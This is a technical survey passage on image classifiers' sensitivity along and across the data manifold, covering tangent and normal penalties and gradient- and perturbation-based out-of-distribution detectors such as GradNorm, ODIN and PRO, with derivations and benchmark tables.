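Yu and colleagues penalize both kinds of sensitivity, each with its own strength. They build on virtual adversarial training (VAT), which penalizes the largest change in the predicted probabilities that a perturbation $r$ of limited length can cause:

$$\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(p(y\mid x),\,p(y\mid x+r)\big).$$

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) compares the network's prediction at an image with its prediction nearby, so it needs no label. For a small perturbation $r$, the distance between the two predictions is about $\tfrac12 r^\top Hr$, where $H$ is the matrix of the distance's second derivatives at $r=0$. The perturbation of a given size that changes the prediction most therefore points along the leading eigenvector of $H$. A few multiplications by $H$ give a good approximation of this direction.

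The tangent penalty restricts $r$ to the tangent space, which Yu and colleagues estimate with a generative model. The normal penalty should restrict $r$ to the perpendicular space, but that required too much computation. They instead discourage overlap between $r$ and one tangent direction, that of the worst tangent perturbation. Their model for FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, has 128 latent dimensions, so the "normal" perturbation can still have components along up to 127 other tangent directions. The normal penalty is therefore close to VAT with one direction removed.

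The table gives test errors when only some of the training images have labels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Method | FashionMNIST, 100 labels | FashionMNIST, 1,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAT | 27.69% | 14.51% | 4.28% | 13.15% |
| Tangent penalty only | 26.45% | 14.02% | 5.62% | 13.87% |
| Normal penalty only | 27.83% | 15.44% | 4.05% | 15.91% |
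| Both penalties | 23.35% | 12.86% | 3.80% | 12.06% |

Using both penalties gave the lowest error on every data set, but neither penalty alone was reliably better than VAT. The normal penalty also covers many tangent directions, so these results are better evidence for treating the worst tangent direction separately than for a clean division between tangent and normal directions.

The error also depended on how accurately the manifold was estimated. On two concentric rings with three labelled points each, VAT misclassified 23.8% of points. Using both penalties reduced the error to 12.45% with a manifold estimated by an autoencoder and to 9.9% with the true manifold. Adding a term that rewards confident predictions reduced the error with the true manifold to zero.

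### Which directions can be flat

Tangent propagation reduces a network's sensitivity along directions tangent to the data manifold, whereas robust training mainly reduces it along normal directions. The two methods are compatible because only some tangent directions, such as the one that turns a 3 into an 8, change the label.

A classifier with ten classes can have first-order sensitivity to at most nine independent directions at any input, because its output probabilities sum to one and their Jacobian therefore has rank nine at most. If the manifold has 100 tangent directions at an image, at least 91 independent ones have no first-order effect on the probabilities, whatever the network has learned. Tangent propagation influences which directions these are. When the designer supplies the tangents, they include shifts and rotations. Rifai and colleagues penalized sensitivity along all the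 leading tangents at each image, on the grounds that most of them do not change its class.

A network's output can be flat at a training point even along a direction that eventually changes the label. The function $3a^2-2a^3$ from the first toy example has zero slope at both training points but still rises from 0 to 1 between them. A tangent penalty therefore conflicts with accuracy mainly at images close to a class boundary, or when a strong penalty at many closely spaced points leaves the output nowhere to change.

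A classifier never needs to be sensitive to normal directions at a data point, because its accuracy on the manifold does not depend on that sensitivity. Normal directions can still separate the classes. In the two-ring example, the output has to change along the normal somewhere in the gap between the rings, but it can be flat near each ring as long as the penalty does not extend across the gap.

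### Denoisers and flow models

A classifier or autoencoder trained on clean images can respond in almost any way to changes normal to the manifold without affecting its loss. For example, if the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, the map $(a,b)\mapsto(a+cb,\,0)$ reproduces every data point exactly for any $c$. If training adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to $b$ and requires the network to return the clean point, the noise contributes $c^2\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error, so the best value of $c$ is zero.

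In *MaDeL*, the same calculation for data with variance $v$ along some direction shows that the best linear denoiser multiplies movement in that direction by

$$\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}.$$

A normal direction has no variance, so the denoiser removes movement along it completely. In each direction, weight decay shrinks a linear model's weights by the same factor that the denoiser applies to movement, with $\lambda$ in place of $\sigma^2$. The factors match because adding noise to every input adds $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$ to the linear model's expected squared loss, which is a weight decay penalty. Training a classifier on noisy images with unchanged labels therefore also produces contraction in the normal directions.

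Training on noisy inputs makes the loss depend on how the network responds to changes normal to the data manifold, but the target determines what that response should be. *MaDeL* trains some features to recover the clean point and others to recover the noise. On a helix, the tangent part of the squared Jacobian was 16 to 45 times the normal part for the clean-point features and 0.02 to 0.04 times the normal part for the noise features.

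Flow matching, a method for training image generators, also covers points off the manifold. The network learns a velocity field that carries random noise $x_0$ at time 0 to a data point $x_1$ at time 1 along the path $x_t=(1-t)x_0+tx_1$. If $Q_t(x)$ is the expected endpoint given that the path is at $x$ at time $t$, the velocity is

$$v_t(x)=\frac{Q_t(x)-x}{1-t},$$

so the network has to learn a denoiser $Q_t$ at every noise level. Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, work out what happens to a small perturbation on the way. They show that $Q_t$ does not respond to a perturbation normal to the manifold at the endpoint $x_1$. The normal part $\xi$ of the perturbation then satisfies $d\xi/dt=-\xi/(1-t)$, and its solution is

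$$\xi(t)=\frac{1-t}{1-t_0}\,\xi(t_0).$$

By $t=0.98$, a normal perturbation made at $t_0=0.5$ has shrunk to 4% of its original size, and it vanishes at the end. A tangent perturbation approaches a finite, nonzero size, which is at most double its original size if it starts at $t_0=0.5$. The generator therefore turns a small change in the noise into a movement along the manifold.

The theorem assumes that training pairs noise with data to minimize the average squared distance between them over the two whole distributions. In practice, training pairs them within small batches. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, the practical version approaches the ideal one as the batches grow in size and number, though the proof does not extend to $t=1$.

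Their experiments fit the theory. In a model trained on MNIST, about 100 eigenvalues of the velocity field's rescaled Jacobian were clearly larger than the rest at $t=0.98$. They interpret the corresponding directions as tangent, and their number falls within the range that Stanczuk and colleagues estimated for the dimension of MNIST. With CIFAR-10, random changes to the starting noise barely changed the generated image, while changes along the most sensitive directions altered it slightly.

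### Whether anyone still uses these penalties

In image classification, training on transformed copies appears to have largely replaced explicit tangent penalties. The copies take little compute to make, require no model of the manifold, and impose nearly the same constraint when the transformations are small. As early as 2018, Yu and colleagues found that augmentation reduced VAT's error on CIFAR-10 from 13.15% to 10.55%, a larger gain than the separate penalties achieved without it. Combining the penalties with augmentation reduced the error further, to 8.85%.

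Researchers are still developing losses for generative models that treat tangent and normal directions differently. *MaDeL*, from October 2026, compares generated and real samples using two sets of features. On maps of earthquakes, fires, floods and volcanoes, using both sets lowered the average error from 5.89° to 5.59°, while using either alone raised it above 6°. On protein backbones, the method reduced clashes between atoms but did not make the proteins easier to design.

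Augmentation does not replace the part of these methods that sets sensitivity in directions normal to the data manifold. Shifting a digit can put ink on previously blank border pixels, which lets training change some weights that would otherwise stay at their starting values. But a shifted digit is still a digit, so shifted copies do little to constrain the network's response to faint random noise.

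## Gradient size as a sign of an unfamiliar input

If a trained network is less sensitive to changes in its input near the training data than elsewhere, a large gradient might indicate an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Several OOD detectors use the size of a gradient, but most differentiate with respect to the network's weights, not its input. Such a detector can work well whether or not the network is more sensitive off the data manifold.

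### Input gradients and weight gradients

Let $h$ be the activations that feed a classifier's last layer, $f=Wh+b$ the logits, and $\delta$ the derivative of some loss $L$ with respect to the logits. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}=\delta\,h^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=J^\top\delta ,$$

where $J$ is the input Jacobian of the logits. The Jacobian doesn't appear in the weight gradient. If two images produce the same $h$, their last-layer weight gradients are identical, even if the network is ten times as steep at one image as at the other.

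In earlier layers, the weight gradient and the input gradient share a factor. For a fully connected first layer with weights $W_1$, let $e$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's weighted sums. The weight gradient is then $e\,x^\top$ and the input gradient is $W_1^\top e$, so both scale with $e$.

Researchers sometimes confuse weight gradients with input gradients. GradNorm, the best-known detector based on gradient size, uses the norm of a gradient with respect to selected weights, typically those of the last layer. *DAVIS* (2026) describes it correctly, but *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents it as the norm of an input gradient.

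### GradNorm

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced GradNorm. They measure how far the predicted probabilities $p$ are from the uniform distribution $u$ over $C$ classes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(u\,\|\,p)=-\frac1C\sum_{j}\log p_j-\log C .$$

GradNorm computes the KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the network's softmax output. This divergence is zero when every class has the same probability, and it grows as the prediction concentrates on one class. The method then takes the gradient of the divergence with respect to the last-layer weights and sums the absolute values of its entries to get the score. It needs no label and never updates the weights.

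GradNorm was tested on a 101-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, with unfamiliar images from four collections of plants and animals, scenes, and textures. Familiar images had larger gradients, the opposite of what one would expect from a measure of off-manifold sensitivity. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, GradNorm wrongly accepted 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones, an error rate known as FPR95. The best earlier method in the comparison, the energy score $\log\sum_j e^{f_j}$, had an FPR95 of 71.0%, and the difference is the reported gain of up to 16.33 points. The AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, rose from 82.7% to 86.3%.

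Gradients from the first block of layers gave an FPR95 of 73.5% and gradients from the fourth block gave 65.1%, both worse than gradients from the last layer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that GradNorm detects input sensitivity, since the last layer's gradient is the only one of the three that doesn't include it. GradNorm also did worse on larger networks. Making the 101-layer network three times as wide raised FPR95 from about 56% to 66%.

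### Feature size times confidence

The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to logit $j$ is $p_j-1/C$, so the gradient for the weight that connects feature $i$ to logit $j$ is $h_i(p_j-1/C)$. Summing the absolute values over all weights gives

$$S=\Big(\sum_i|h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_j\Big|p_j-\frac1C\Big|\Big).$$

The score is therefore the norm of the feature vector multiplied by the distance of the prediction from uniform. Suppose a network with ten classes assigns probability 1 to one class, and the feature norm is 100. The distance from uniform is $0.9+9\times0.1=1.8$, so the score is 180. If the top probability is instead 0.5, the rest is spread evenly over the other nine classes, and the feature norm is 60, the distance is 0.8 and the score is 48.

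Huang and colleagues derived this factorisation and tested each factor separately. Feature size alone gave an FPR95 of 71.0% and distance from uniform alone gave 73.2%, so most of GradNorm's advantage came from combining them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also attributes the larger gradients of familiar inputs to their more peaked predictions.

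Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the gradient is unnecessary. They point out that the second factor is twice the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the prediction and the uniform distribution. A forward pass is enough to compute both factors, and there is no reason to prefer this pair over others.

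Igoe and colleagues compared several alternatives to GradNorm. They first took networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or the house numbers of SVHN and used the other two data sets as unfamiliar inputs. The total variation distance alone had an average AUROC of 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm, so multiplying by feature size, as GradNorm does, made the detector worse. Feature size did help on ImageNet, tested with the same four collections that Huang and colleagues used. The product of feature size and the energy score averaged 87.9%, compared with 86.4% for GradNorm, and was better on all four collections. Measuring feature size with a different norm, instead of the sum of absolute values, raised the average to 91.7%, but they chose that norm using the test data, so this last gain is probably overstated.

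This is strong evidence that GradNorm works because it combines confidence with feature size. The factorisation is exact, and other combinations of the two perform at least as well. But this evidence applies only to last-layer gradients and doesn't rule out useful information in the gradients of earlier layers.

### Why the sign depends on the loss

A year before GradNorm, Lee and AlRegib (2020) found larger weight gradients for unfamiliar inputs in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. They compute the loss with a "confounding label", which no training image had. In their detection experiments, this label marks every class as present. They reason that a familiar image only requires the network to connect features it already has to the strange label, whereas an unfamiliar image also requires new features, and so a larger change to the weights.

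*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network trained on the digits 0 and 6. The network has learned features for curves but not for straight lines, so it can only approximate a handwritten 1 using curve features.

The size of the gradient depends on the label in the loss, so the results of Huang and colleagues and of Lee and AlRegib don't contradict each other. When Huang and colleagues replaced the uniform target with the class that the network predicted, the gradients of familiar images became smaller than those of unfamiliar ones. With this target, the second factor of the score becomes $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the top probability. In the ten-class example, the score of the certain prediction falls from 180 to 0, and the score of the uncertain one rises from 48 to 60.

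Training minimises the loss on the correct class, so the gradients of that loss are small on images that the network classifies confidently and correctly. If the loss instead compares the network's output with a uniform distribution over the classes, it penalises that confidence and the gradients are large. Detectors for generative models follow the first pattern and associate small gradients with familiar inputs. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes scores that treat an input as unfamiliar if it would cause a large change in the model's parameters.

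The predicted-class score was also a much worse detector, with an FPR95 48 points higher than GradNorm's on one collection of scenes. The factorisation suggests that this is because the score's two factors partly cancel. Familiar images tend to have larger features, which raise the score, but also higher confidence, which lowers it.

Confidence explains Lee and AlRegib's result less fully. Their loss is binary cross-entropy, although Igoe and colleagues describe it as cross-entropy with a uniform target, which is GradNorm's loss. Binary cross-entropy passes each logit separately through the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With an all-ones label, the size of the error at logit $j$ is $(1-\sigma(f_j))/C$. If one of ten logits is 10 and the others are 0, these errors add up to 0.45. Subtracting 10 from every logit raises the total to 0.95, though the softmax probabilities stay the same. The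 gradient therefore depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax training doesn't determine.

Lee and AlRegib demonstrated the difference in gradient size with a network trained on MNIST, using colour images as the unfamiliar inputs. The pixel values of these images may also have contributed to the difference. Each layer's weight gradient scales with the activations that feed the layer, and MNIST images are mostly black, so images that fill the frame could produce larger gradients in the first layer for that reason alone.

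Lee and AlRegib's detector doesn't depend on whether unfamiliar images give larger or smaller gradients. They trained a small second network to tell familiar from unfamiliar images using the squared gradient length for each set of weights in the first network. It separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 99.8%, but it had trained on gradients from the same unfamiliar data set that supplied the test images, an advantage a deployed detector wouldn't have. When Huang and colleagues repeated the method with random noise in place of the unfamiliar training images, its FPR95 was 15.45 points higher than GradNorm's.

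Igoe and colleagues also question the idea that these gradients measure how many new features an input requires. A network can fit a single image to any label by adjusting only its last layer. They therefore designed a score whose loss also includes one familiar image from each class, so that the network must tell the images apart to fit them all. If missing features were the signal, gradients from the whole network should detect unfamiliar inputs better than gradients from the last layer. Whole-network gradients did worse, with an average AUROC of 78.7% compared with 92.5% for the last layer. The experiment didn't use the all-ones label, so it weakens Lee and AlRegib's explanation but doesn't test their method.

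### Detectors that use the direction of the gradient

A gradient's direction may contain information that its size doesn't. *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) collects last-layer features from a small sample of familiar images (ten per class for ImageNet) and finds the subspace that contains 97% of their squared size. It then projects a new input's weight gradient onto this subspace and treats a small projection as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The paper reports an FPR95 2.71 to 8.05 points below strong earlier methods.

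This score also factors. If $P$ projects onto the subspace, the projected gradient is $\delta\,(Ph)^\top$, and its length is $\|\delta\|\,\|Ph\|$. The score therefore depends on the direction of the feature vector $h$, but not on the direction of $\delta$. GradOrth measures how much of $h$ lies among familiar features, which reflects location in activation space rather than sensitivity.

A related method treats an input as unfamiliar if its feature vector has a large residual, the part outside such a subspace. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, this works less well than one might expect because familiar inputs typically have longer feature vectors, measured from the average, and length also increases the residual. GradOrth should be less affected, since longer features and better alignment with the subspace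 both increase its score.

In *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) use gradients from the whole network. They differentiate the negative of the energy score, which needs no label, to get a vector with one entry per weight. Distances between vectors this long are unreliable, so they reduce each vector to far fewer coordinates, using either PCA or the average gradient of each class. In a test with ten classes, 200 principal components lost less than 1% of the squared length of a typical gradient, while the ten class averages lost over 40%. They then used the shortened vectors in place of features in existing detectors. On ImageNet, an ensemble reached an FPR95 of 19.6%, 11.15 points below the best earlier method.

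These gradients include terms from the early layers, so the factorisation doesn't apply to them, and Wu and colleagues may be using information that confidence and feature size don't provide. That information could include some input sensitivity, but their results don't separate input sensitivity from everything else in the gradient.

In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) study how gradient directions vary around an input. The directions that would raise the predicted class's score are fairly consistent near a familiar image but conflict near an unfamiliar one. Their detector suppresses the features responsible for false confidence and estimates the new output with a linear approximation. This comes closer to studying how the network behaves around an input, but it concerns the consistency of the response rather than its size.

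### Results on OpenOOD

Papers on OOD detection often use different networks and test sets, which makes their gains hard to compare. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about 40 methods under the same conditions. It classes unfamiliar images as "near" if they resemble the training data or are hard to detect, and "far" otherwise. For CIFAR-10, the near images come from CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, and the far images include digits and textures. The table compares GradNorm with the simplest detector, which uses only the highest class probability. Each cell gives the near and far AUROC.

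| Training data | GradNorm | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% / 57.6% | 88.0% / 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% / 69.1% | 80.3% / 77.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 72.8% / 84.3% | 83.3% / 90.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 73.0% / 90.3% | 76.0% / 85.2% |

GradNorm does better only on far images with the full ImageNet, a setting close to the one where Huang and colleagues introduced it. On CIFAR-10 it is barely better than guessing.

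The failure on CIFAR-10 probably comes from feature size, since the highest probability works well on the same networks. When a network is very confident, the confidence factor hardly varies. With ten classes, it is 1.80 when the highest probability is 0.9999 and 1.78 when it is 0.99, so a difference of just over 1% in feature size can reverse the ranking. But in Igoe and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN, feature size raised the AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. Their networks came from a public library, while Zhang and colleagues trained their own, so the usefulness of feature size seems to depend on the network.

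GradNorm hasn't done better in later comparisons. *BootOOD* (2025) reports 53.8% on near and 58.6% on far images for CIFAR-10, almost the same as in OpenOOD. In an ImageNet-based comparison, *RankOOD* (2025) reports GradNorm averages of 82.7 for near and 66.5 for far images, against 54.8 and 35.4 when the highest probability is used as the score. These appear to be FPR95 values, for which lower is better. *DAVIS* (January 2026) describes GradNorm alongside other detectors, but no 2026 result appears to contradict these findings.

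Newer gradient methods do better. *GROOD* (2023), which needs no retraining, reports an AUROC of 78.9% on near and 94.8% on far images for the full ImageNet. ASH, which discards most of a network's activations and uses no gradients, scores about the same in the OpenOOD table, at 78.2% and 95.7%. The table doesn't include GradOrth or Wu and colleagues' method, so their reported gains lack the same independent check.

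### Approximate mass, an input-gradient score

A few detectors do measure the input gradient. The simplest score, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* calls GradNorm, is the norm of the input gradient of the loss for the predicted class. Like the probability Jacobian, it shrinks when the network is confident, so an unfamiliar image can score lower than a familiar one even when its logit slope is larger. With two classes, an unfamiliar image with a predicted-class probability of $p=0.999$ and a logit slope of 10 scores 0.01, while a familiar image with $p=0.9$ and a slope of 1 scores 0.1.

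Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, propose a score that avoids this. They treat a classifier's logits as a model of the images themselves, with density

$$p(x)=\frac1Z\sum_j e^{f_j(x)} .$$

Nobody can compute the constant $Z$ for a real network, but it doesn't depend on $x$ and drops out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_x\log p(x)=\sum_j p_j(x)\,\nabla_x f_j(x).$$

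The gradient of the model's log-density with respect to the input is an average of the rows of the logit Jacobian, weighted by the class probabilities, so it measures sensitivity. Grathwohl and colleagues call the negative of its length the approximate mass. A point can have high density and still be an unlikely sample if the density around it is low. In that case the density changes quickly near the point, so the gradient is large.

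JEM is a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 and model its images at the same time. Training raises $\log\sum_j e^{f_j}$ at real images and lowers it at samples the model generates by taking noisy steps along the gradient of that quantity. The table gives AUROC for several scores. Glow is a generative model whose density can be computed exactly.

| Model and score | SVHN | Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 | Faces |
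|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, density | 67% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, approximate mass | 83% | 78% | 82% | 79% |
| JEM, highest probability | 89% | 75% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, highest probability | 93% | 77% | 85% | 62% |
| Glow, approximate mass | 95% | 27% | 46% | 29% |

In JEM, approximate mass was a much better sign of an unfamiliar input than the density itself, though the highest probability did better on two of the four test sets. The interpolated images are especially relevant because they lie between data points, and so are off the manifold in the first sense. JEM's gradient was larger at an interpolated image than at a real one in 78% of random pairs. In Glow, this happened in only 27% of pairs, so models trained on images are not always steeper between data points.

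JEM's success is also weak evidence about ordinary classifiers. JEM's training shapes the approximate mass directly, but ordinary training doesn't determine it, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the approximate mass without changing the predicted probabilities. JEM was also less accurate than an ordinary network, classifying 92.9% of test images correctly compared with 95.8%, and its training runs regularly diverged and had to be restarted.

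*Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More* (2021) applies the approximate mass score to another classifier that also models its images, and reports better detection than JEM. OpenOOD's main table has no entry for approximate mass, and there appears to be no recent benchmark result for it on ordinary classifiers.

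## Response to perturbation as a sign of an unfamiliar input

Some detectors change the input slightly and measure how much the network's confidence changes. For a small change, this is nearly the same as measuring the size of the gradient with respect to the input. These detectors therefore come closer than GradNorm, which uses weight gradients, to testing whether networks are more sensitive at unfamiliar inputs. The two best-known ones are based on opposite assumptions about whether networks are more sensitive there.

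### ODIN rewards steepness

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, modify the highest class probability in two ways. They divide the logits by a temperature $T$,

$$S(x;T)=\max_i\frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}},$$

and they move every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the result:

$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log S(x;T)\big).$$

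Their detector, ODIN, accepts an image as familiar if $S(\tilde x;T)$ exceeds a threshold. It works because, in their experiments, the step raised the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

To first order, the step raises $\log S$ by $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\log S\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, so ODIN adds a bonus for a large input gradient. At $T=1$, the softmax would shrink that bonus for images the network classifies confidently. At $T=1{,}000$, a value Liang and colleagues use, $\log S$ is close to a constant plus $(f_{\hat y}-\bar f)/T$, where $f_{\hat y}$ is the highest logit and $\bar f$ is the average logit. The bonus then depends on the slope of the logits.

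In early tests with a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3% of cropped images from a small version of ImageNet, compared with 34.7% for the highest probability alone. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, ODIN reduced the rate from 67.8% to 17.3%. The improvement was smaller for a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

Liang and colleagues chose the temperature $T$ and the step size $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar data set, though they report that it hardly matters which unfamiliar images are used for tuning. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) proposes a way to choose the step size without any unfamiliar images. The temperature may also improve detection more than the input step does, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states.

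ODIN has since done much worse. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested it with the OpenOOD benchmark's ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Its average FPR95 over six unfamiliar data sets was 63.8%, compared with 37.2% for the highest probability. The two methods did about equally well on MNIST digits, but on CIFAR-100 images, which are nearer to the training data, FPR95 was 77.0% for ODIN and 53.1% for the highest probability.

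Chen and colleagues argue that ODIN falsely raises the network's confidence on such images, while its confidence on familiar images is already too high to rise much. This explanation makes sense at ordinary temperatures but not at $T=1{,}000$, where every score is close to one divided by the number of classes. Part of the loss may come from using logits at all, because the energy score also uses them, without any perturbation, and had an FPR95 of 48.2% on the same networks.

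### PRO penalizes steepness

Chen and colleagues propose stepping the other way. Their method, PRO, takes any score $g$ that is high for familiar images, such as the highest probability, and looks for the lowest value nearby. Starting from the image $x_0$, it repeats

$$x_t=x_{t-1}-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla g(x_{t-1})\big)$$

for $K$ steps and returns the smallest of $g(x_0),\dots,g(x_K)$. One small step lowers the score by about $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla g\|_1$, so PRO subtracts what ODIN adds.

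PRO perturbs an image to lower the network's confidence, and relies on confidence falling further for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. In histograms of the change in confidence after one step on CIFAR-10 networks, familiar images cluster near zero and unfamiliar ones spread much more widely. With a large step, the network became more confident on many unfamiliar images even though the step followed the downhill direction, because the slope changed along the way. PRO therefore keeps the lowest confidence over all the steps instead of the final value.

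The table gives average FPR95 and AUROC on CIFAR-10. GEN is an entropy-related score that is high when the class probabilities are concentrated. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

| Method | Default network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 37.2% / 89.8% | 32.9% / 91.6% |
| ODIN | 63.8% / 86.3% | 68.7% / 78.8% |
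| GEN | 41.0% / 90.3% | 42.9% / 92.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 27.5% / 92.2% | 30.0% / 93.3% |
| PRO with highest probability | 31.4% / 90.1% | 26.4% / 91.6% |
| PRO with GEN | 29.6% / 91.8% | 19.8% / 95.0% |

On the default network, PRO improves both scores it starts from, but the nearest-neighbour detector is still slightly better. On the robust network, PRO with GEN clearly performs best.

The advantage mostly disappears with more classes. On the default CIFAR-100 network, PRO changed GEN's FPR95 from 54.4% to 54.7% on near images and from 56.7% to 56.1% on far ones. On ImageNet, the changes were from 65.3% to 65.1% and from 35.6% to 37.2%. PRO did better on an ImageNet network trained with PixMix, a form of data augmentation, where it lowered the FPR95 of an entropy score from 64.7% to 61.7% on near images and from 46.2% to 41.8% on far ones. Chen and colleagues found that the same perturbation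 changes the scores of familiar images more as the number of classes grows, which leaves a smaller difference between familiar and unfamiliar images for PRO to use. Methods that modify a network's activations still performed best on ImageNet.

PRO also requires a lot of computation. With $K$ steps it needs $K+1$ forward passes and $K$ backward passes, and Chen and colleagues allow up to seven steps. Their example setting for GEN on CIFAR-10 uses five steps, so each image takes six forward and five backward passes. ODIN needs only one extra forward pass and one backward pass, as *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) notes, and the highest probability requires no computation beyond the prediction itself.

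Softmax saturation probably doesn't explain why ODIN and PRO differ about the slope. It could make probabilities steeper at unfamiliar images even if logits were steeper at familiar ones. But PRO also reached an FPR95 of 31.9% on the default network with a temperature-scaled probability, for which the example setting is $T=1{,}000$. Saturation is negligible at that temperature, so this network's logits are probably steeper at unfamiliar images too. Nobody seems to have directly compared the logit slopes of the older DenseNets and the newer ResNets.

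### Why a robust network might help

Robust training limits how far confidence can fall near familiar images. Suppose the worst cross-entropy loss within the allowed perturbation averages less than $\mathcal E$ over familiar data. The loss is minus the log of the correct class's probability, and the highest probability is at least as large as the correct class's, so

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}p_{\max}(x+\delta)\Big]\;>\;e^{-\mathcal E}.$$

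If $\mathcal E=0.1$, the average stays above 0.90 no matter which perturbations an adversary chooses. If $\mathcal E=2.3$, the bound is 0.10, which any ten-class network can meet by guessing.

Robust training flattens the network around training images, but its objective includes no unfamiliar images and so doesn't directly constrain the network around them. Their scores can therefore fall further under perturbation, though this isn't guaranteed. If robust training also flattened the network around unfamiliar images, PRO would not benefit from it.

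The experiments support this argument less than the table suggests. The robust network came from a ranking of networks by their resistance to common corruptions, such as noise and blur, so it may not satisfy the bound's assumption about worst-case perturbations. The table's figures also come from a single trained network. On three others from the same collection, PRO raised GEN's average FPR95 from 21.4% to 23.9% and from 25.2% to 27.2%, and lowered it from 24.2% to 23.9%, so resistance to common corruptions is evidently not enough for PRO to help.

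### Sensitivity or distance to the decision boundary

How far a perturbation lowers confidence depends on the image's initial margin as well as on how steep the network is. With two classes, let $z$ be the margin (the higher logit minus the lower one) and let $G=\|\nabla z\|_1$. If the slope is constant over a small step of size $\varepsilon$, the highest probability goes from $\sigma(z)$ to $\sigma(z-\varepsilon G)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Suppose the network is equally steep at two images and the step reduces both margins by 0.5. The probability falls by 0.0016 for an image with an initial margin of 6 and by 0.109, or 68 times as much, for one with a margin of 1. Unfamiliar images tend to have smaller margins, so histograms of score changes would show larger falls for them even if the network were no steeper there.

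PRO's improvement in detection is better evidence of differences in slope than the histograms are. With two classes, equal slopes would lower every margin by the same amount and leave the ranking of the images unchanged, so any improvement requires differences in slope. With ten classes this holds only approximately, because the other logits can also affect the ranking. Applied to the highest probability, PRO lowered FPR95 by about six points on both networks, but AUROC rose by only 0.2 points on the default network and not at all on the robust one. The slope seems to help near the 95% threshold without improving the overall ranking much.

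Even a real difference in slope might have little to do with unfamiliarity, because networks can be steepest around their decision boundaries, as Humayun and colleagues found on MNIST, and ambiguous familiar images also lie close to a boundary. PRO's score is closely related to boundary distance, since $z-\varepsilon G$ is positive exactly when changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ is not enough to reach the boundary. Another detector, fDBD, estimates this distance directly and assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie closer to the boundary.

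These explanations could be separated by pairing each unfamiliar image with a familiar one that has the same predicted class and logit margin, perturbing both equally, and comparing how far their logits move. If the unfamiliar image's logits moved further in only half of the pairs, the detector would be using little beyond the margin. If they moved further in a clear majority of pairs, that would show that the network is steeper at unfamiliar inputs. It would not show anything about normal directions, because a photograph of an unfamiliar object has no tangent space on the training manifold.

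Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran almost exactly this control, but to detect misclassified images instead of unfamiliar ones. They applied six mild changes to each image: a small rotation, blur, noise, JPEG compression, and slight increases in brightness and contrast. If a change moves the logits by a vector $\Delta$, it can alter the predicted label only if

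$$z\;\le\;\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|,$$

because the winning logit and its rival have to close the gap between them, and the absolute changes in two entries of $\Delta$ add up to at most $\sqrt2\,\|\Delta\|$. Whether a label survives therefore depends on the margin, which the unperturbed output already contains, and on the size of the movement.

To separate the effect of logit movement from that of margin, Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and tested whether the logits of misclassified images moved further than those of correctly classified images in the same group. Over 84 runs, the AUROC averaged 51.5% and exceeded 50%, or chance level, in only 37. So for errors on ordinary images, stability under small changes mostly measures the margin. The result may not carry over to OOD inputs, because both sets of images came from the same source.

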